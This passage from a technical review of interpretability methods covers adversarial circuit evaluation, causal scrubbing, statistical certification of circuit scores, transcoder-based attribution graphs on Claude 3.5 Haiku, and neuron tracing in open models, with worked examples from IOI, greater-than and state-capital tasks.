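An average can hide prompts on which the circuit fails completely. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such prompts by pairing each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, for a million pairs per task. The table gives the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's.

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
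|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

Even the average for IOI is high. If the model were certain of its answer, a divergence of 5.15 (in natural-log units) would mean the circuit gave that answer a probability of only 0.6%.

The worst cases can suggest what is missing from a circuit. For IOI, they often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in these cases. For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs had the same corrupted prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word wasn't in the clean prompt. The greater-than circuit had no such pattern. Its worst pairs combined a late year such as 94 with the corrupted year 01,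 and the circuit's top answer still matched the model's in all ten.

Some of these failures may come from the corrupted prompts. In the original IOI data, the two prompts in a pair differ only in their names, but here they could also differ in the place and the object. Replacing the activity outside the circuit could therefore bring in the wrong object, which the circuit was never meant to handle.

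The method takes many runs but is feasible. Bounding the 99th percentile with 95% probability takes about 1,050 independent samples, and bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% probability takes about 31,000. No number of samples can bound the maximum. The search also covers only the prompts that the templates can produce, and the IOI data had only eight possible objects.

### Testing the explanation as well as the circuit

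A circuit could pass all of these tests even if the researcher has misunderstood its parts, because the tests leave those parts to compute as usual. Causal scrubbing, introduced by Chan and colleagues in 2022, also tests the explanation of each part. As Miller and colleagues describe it, the researcher replaces an activation with its value on another input that should be equivalent according to the explanation. If a component supposedly detects only whether a number is even, its value on any other even number should work just as well. The researcher makes these replacements throughout the circuit and outside it, and the output should not change.

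This kind of replacement showed that the S-Inhibition heads send a name signal as well as a position signal. If they sent only the position signal, their outputs from a sentence with an unrelated name in that position would have worked equally well, but the logit difference fell. A faithfulness test would have missed the name signal because it leaves these heads' outputs unchanged.

A drawback of causal scrubbing is that it treats each path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them all, and then go through the MLP or skip it. That makes 26 options per layer and about 10¹⁷ paths in total, even without counting token positions. Miller and colleagues say the approach is often intractable and left it out of their experiments. Causal scrubbing probably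 doesn't avoid context distortion either, since it combines activations from many prompts in one run.

### Checking a score while still experimenting

Researchers rarely fix an experiment in advance. They look at early results, stop when a score seems good enough, or try more of the interventions that caused failures, and any of these can make an ordinary confidence interval misleading. Asiaee's method, certified interventional fidelity, accounts for these practices. The researcher first states which prompts and interventions the claim covers and chooses a score that ranges from 0 to 1. The method then estimates the average score over all of those prompts and interventions.

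If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance and looks only once, it is enough to have

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

for the estimate to be within ε of the true average with probability 1 − δ. An error of at most 0.05 with 95% probability takes 738 tests, and an error of at most 0.01 takes about 18,400.

For researchers who check results as they go, Asiaee gives intervals that are valid at every n simultaneously. The simplest version replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²), which sums to δ over all n. After 738 tests, the margin is 0.11 instead of 0.05, and reaching 0.05 takes about 4,200 tests. A version that adapts to how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

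The method also lets researchers concentrate on likely failures. Suppose a tenth of the corrupted prompts for the docstring circuit contain "file", and a researcher who has noticed the problem uses them in half the tests. Each result from these prompts gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each other result gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted average still estimates the score for the original mixture, so the researcher can study the failures without making the circuit look worse than it is.

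On IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, Asiaee found that some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support. The same kind of analysis could separate real misrankings from near-ties in the study by Geng and colleagues. But the guarantee covers only the original claim. If a researcher adds a head to the circuit after seeing a failure, the new claim needs fresh tests or a correction for the number of circuits tried. A narrow interval also can't make up for a badly chosen score. With enough tests, the method could certify a circuit's score under zero ablation very precisely, even if that score came from context distortion.

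## Attribution graphs built on a substitute model

A circuit made of heads and MLP layers can be hard to explain even when it is correct, because each of these components does many unrelated jobs, as single neurons often do. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method that replaces the MLP layers with units that are easier to interpret and traces a circuit through those units. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The resulting attribution graph shows how the substitute model reaches its answer on one prompt, but the original model may reach the same answer in a different way.

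### Replacing the MLP layers

A transcoder is a network trained to imitate an MLP layer. It has far more units than the layer has neurons, but training penalises it for using many of them at once. Researchers call these units features and label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most. For example, one feature might be active mainly on text about Texas.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Their largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active at each token.

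With every MLP layer replaced, an 18-layer research model kept the same top prediction on only 50% of test prompts. The test left out easy prompts, where the original model was at least 80% confident. Errors build up because each layer's features read from a residual stream that earlier errors have already changed.

To study a particular prompt, they therefore build a substitute that matches the original model exactly on that prompt:

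1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, its normalisation factors and the outputs of its MLP layers.
2. Replace the MLP layers with transcoder features. At each layer and token, add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's.
3. Hold the error terms, attention patterns and normalisation factors at these values.

The exact match is not evidence that the features are right. A transcoder that always outputs zero would match too, because the error terms would make up the whole difference.

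### Edges, influence and pruning

With these values fixed, each feature affects the input of later features linearly. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w is the effective weight, or how much the target's input changes for each unit of that activation. The weight adds up all the routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Routes through other features count as separate edges.

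In an example with invented numbers, a "say Austin" feature is active only when its input is above 1. It receives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 from a "Texas" feature, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 from a "say a capital" feature and −0.2 from error terms, so its input and its activation are both 2.1. Removing the "Texas" feature lowers the input to 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls to 0. The edge of 1.5 is correct for the original run, but it is smaller than the 2.1 drop in activation that the ablation causes.

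A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total for all edges entering the same node. If N is the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, typically a tenth of all nodes. They then group similar features by hand.

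### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised this answer or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas, and the graph that Lindsey and colleagues found contains both routes. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and both the "Texas" and "say a capital" features lead to "say Austin". The graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

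They tested this account in the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

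They also ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found "California" features. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the original prompt and activated the "California" ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because the model had to combine the new state with the unchanged request for a capital. The experiment doesn't show how much of the original answer came from that step and how much from the shortcut.

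### Interventions that are bound to succeed

Some of these tests are weaker than they look. A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so researchers change its contribution to the layers up to a chosen one and hold the MLP outputs in those layers fixed. Within that range, the direct effects on other features have to agree with the graph. If the graph has A activating B and B activating C, inhibiting A will therefore weaken B almost automatically. The effects on C and on the answer are the informative results, so Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as their most important evidence.

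The researchers also have some freedom in how they intervene. They often have to push a feature to a negative multiple of its original activation, because setting it to zero may barely affect the output. They typically try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not have regrouped the features to fit the results.

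Ameisen and colleagues ran a broader test on 20 prompts, ablating every feature in each graph and measuring how much the later features changed. Influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the size of the measured change. Large disagreements were uncommon, so the graph is a useful guide to which features to test. But each ablation covered only about three layers, and the comparison ignored whether a feature rose or fell.

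Another test compared how the substitute and the original respond to the same change. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The substitute matched the direction of the response more reliably than its size, and larger transcoders matched the size less accurately. A claim about a long chain of features therefore needs more support than a claim about neighbouring features.

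### How much the graph leaves unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even for those they describe only a small fraction of the mechanism.

Error terms are part of the problem because they feed into later features but have no inputs of their own, so researchers can't trace the graph back past them. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model. When Haiku refused an oddly capitalised request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the request were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace what had set off the refusal.

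Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. Completeness is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. If three steps in a row each receive 10% of their input from error terms, completeness is 0.9 but the replacement score is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73.

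One example graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so 39% of the influence began in error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same prompt gave a completeness of 0.78 but a replacement score of only 0.37. The longer paths in per-layer graphs probably explain much of the gap in replacement score. Pruning also reduces what a graph captures. In a different graph, cutting the number of nodes from 236 to 55 lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

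Results in smaller open models look better. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. These models and prompts differ from Anthropic's, so the scores don't establish that the newer transcoders are better. Training also minimises reconstruction error rather than maximising the replacement score. When Draye and colleagues tried to optimise it directly, the results were unstable.

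### Why the model attended there

Neither score includes the computation that produced the attention patterns, because the method takes those patterns as given. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Ameisen and colleagues' graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to "Sally" because that name followed an earlier "Aunt", which is the interesting part of what an induction head does.

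The graph for a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended had the same problem. It traced the answer "B" mainly to a feature that is active on text following "(b)", which doesn't explain how the model knew that 1945 was correct. Only further investigation revealed three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that they are crucial. An attribution graph for the IOI task would probably leave a similar gap. It could show "Mary" reaching the output through the frozen attention patterns, but not how the S-Inhibition heads had shifted the Name Movers' attention away from "John".

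The graphs also omit inactive features by default. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active unless features for a familiar name suppress them. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing why those features are inactive. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

### The same output by another mechanism

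Even a transcoder with no reconstruction error could work differently from the model. Suppose a model's first MLP layer writes a signal for "Copenhagen", and its second layer reads the signal and strengthens it. A single cross-layer feature in the first layer can imitate both layers' outputs. The results are identical on ordinary text. But if a researcher removes the signal before the second layer reads it, the model's second layer has nothing to strengthen, while the cross-layer feature still supplies the strengthened signal.

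Ameisen and colleagues saw a possible case of this on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The graph from separate transcoders had a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, and "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other across layers. The cross-layer graph collapsed the repeated "Copenhagen" features into the first layer. This made it much easier to read but hid the reinforcement, so it is the less accurate graph if the original model also works this way.

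None of the earlier techniques has this problem, because they intervene on the model's own components or take gradients through them.

### A replication on the greater-than task

The interpretability company Goodfire tried the method on a task that researchers had already explained. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) had traced the greater-than task in GPT-2 small mainly to MLP layers 8 to 11 and the attention heads that feed into them. Some neurons in these layers boost end years later than the start year and suppress earlier ones, with a cutoff that moves with the start year.

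Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features on GPT-2 small. It built a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", then varied the start year and measured which end years each important feature favoured.

Many of the features were relevant, but several didn't behave like the neurons.

- The feature with the strongest input to the answer "18" favoured large numbers, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the start year. It would therefore support "62" even after 1790.
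- Another contributed only when the start year ended in 11.
- A third was active only for start years below 27 and favoured small numbers, which often works against the task.
- A fourth favoured even end years after odd start years.

The features could still combine to give correct answers if many narrow ones covered different start years. This would differ from the neurons' moving dividing line, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Goodfire chose all the features from one prompt, measured each separately by direct logit attribution, and reports no interventions on them. The researchers suggest that aggregating over several prompts might remove some of the distracting features.

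A better test would be to ablate the features in GPT-2 small across many start years. If the narrow feature matters as the graph implies, removing it should damage the answer for 1711 but barely change the answer for 1745.

### Planning ahead in Qwen-3

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) combined attribution graphs with interventions over many prompts. They asked whether a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" has already planned to say "accountant". They studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using the open-source library and transcoders from *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025).

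In the graphs, features for the planned word activated features that favour the correct article. More of the influence passed through the planning features when a model correctly chose "an" than when it got "an" wrong. For "a", which is far more common in English, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction.

The interventions showed a similar contrast. Where the models had answered correctly, setting the planning features to zero made "an" less likely but hardly affected "a". Where they had failed, multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, again with almost no effect on "a". Multiplying random active features didn't help.

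A feature for "accountant" might raise the probability of "an" without the intermediate step in the graph. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while freezing all the others. The effects were much weaker, and multiplying the planning features now hurt as often as it helped. So most of the effect depends on other features, as the graph implies.

These experiments support the graph's general account better than its individual edges. For the interventions, the researchers selected features that were active at the last token and clearly associated with the planned word, rather than selecting them by their influence in the graph. Freezing all the other features at once also can't show which of them carried the effect.

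The models also differed from Haiku on a harder task, writing rhyming verse. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Haiku chose a rhyme such as "rabbit" before starting a line and then wrote the line to end on it. The Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the line to fit it.

### Tracing ordinary neurons

One way to avoid the errors of a substitute is to trace the model's own neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that neuron circuits can be about as sparse as circuits made from sparse autoencoder features, according to Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*. Their method leaves the ordinary run of the model unchanged and scores each neuron by

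neuron's activation × gradient of the summed top five logits

They keep neurons whose score exceeds 0.5% of that sum. The scores are still estimates because the backward pass treats nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers, but no transcoder errors enter the graph. The method still doesn't trace effects through the attention queries and keys, because it blocks gradients there.

On questions about state capitals, neuron tracing in Llama 3.1 8B found much the same two steps as in Haiku. The same researchers also found groups of neurons responsible for a jailbreak, in which a prompt gets the model to give harmful medical advice, and could steer the model's behaviour by changing them. For a practical task like this, training a transcoder first may be unnecessary. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 GPU-hours for a 2-billion-parameter model and about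 3,800 for a 9-billion-parameter one.

They also acknowledge that raw neurons can produce useful graphs, although neurons did worse than transcoders in their comparisons. Those comparisons set weak neuron activations to zero, which neuron tracing doesn't do. But a sparse graph can be hard to read if each neuron responds to several unrelated things.

Transcoder features can be hard to label too. Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature detected any sum ending in 5, but it was for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They also looked for a general "say 'during'" feature in Haiku and found none that was active on all twelve of their test prompts.

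Arora, Wu and colleagues therefore label groups of neurons by which prompt tokens activate them and which outputs they support. On the capitals task, labels from a language model predicted the groups' effects on the output better than human labels did (average correlation of 0.81 versus 0.65). The two kinds of label did about equally well for the groups' inputs.

### Redundancy, erasure and self-repair

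An attribution graph can show edges from both components of the OR circuit, which noising misses, because it splits the computation on the prompt into contributions without removing anything. It also needs no corrupted prompt, so it doesn't depend on which differences a researcher chose to test.

Erasure can still mislead, because the influence score doesn't account for the signs of the edges. In the earlier example, head B cancels head A's contribution of 2, and everything else adds 3. If these were features, the three edges into the output would have shares of 2/7, 2/7 and 3/7. All of B's input comes from A, so A's influence would be 2/7 + 2/7 = 4/7. A would rank first even though removing it doesn't change the output. A researcher can see the cancellation from the signs of the edges, but only by following both paths from A to the output.

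Ameisen and colleagues also keep attention patterns fixed during their interventions, which can hide self-repair. If its attention were frozen, copy-suppression head 10.7 in GPT-2 small would keep attending to "Mary" even after the Name Movers were ablated. An intervention could then agree with the graph but mispredict the effect of an ordinary ablation. Repeating the intervention with attention free to change would show whether the results differ.
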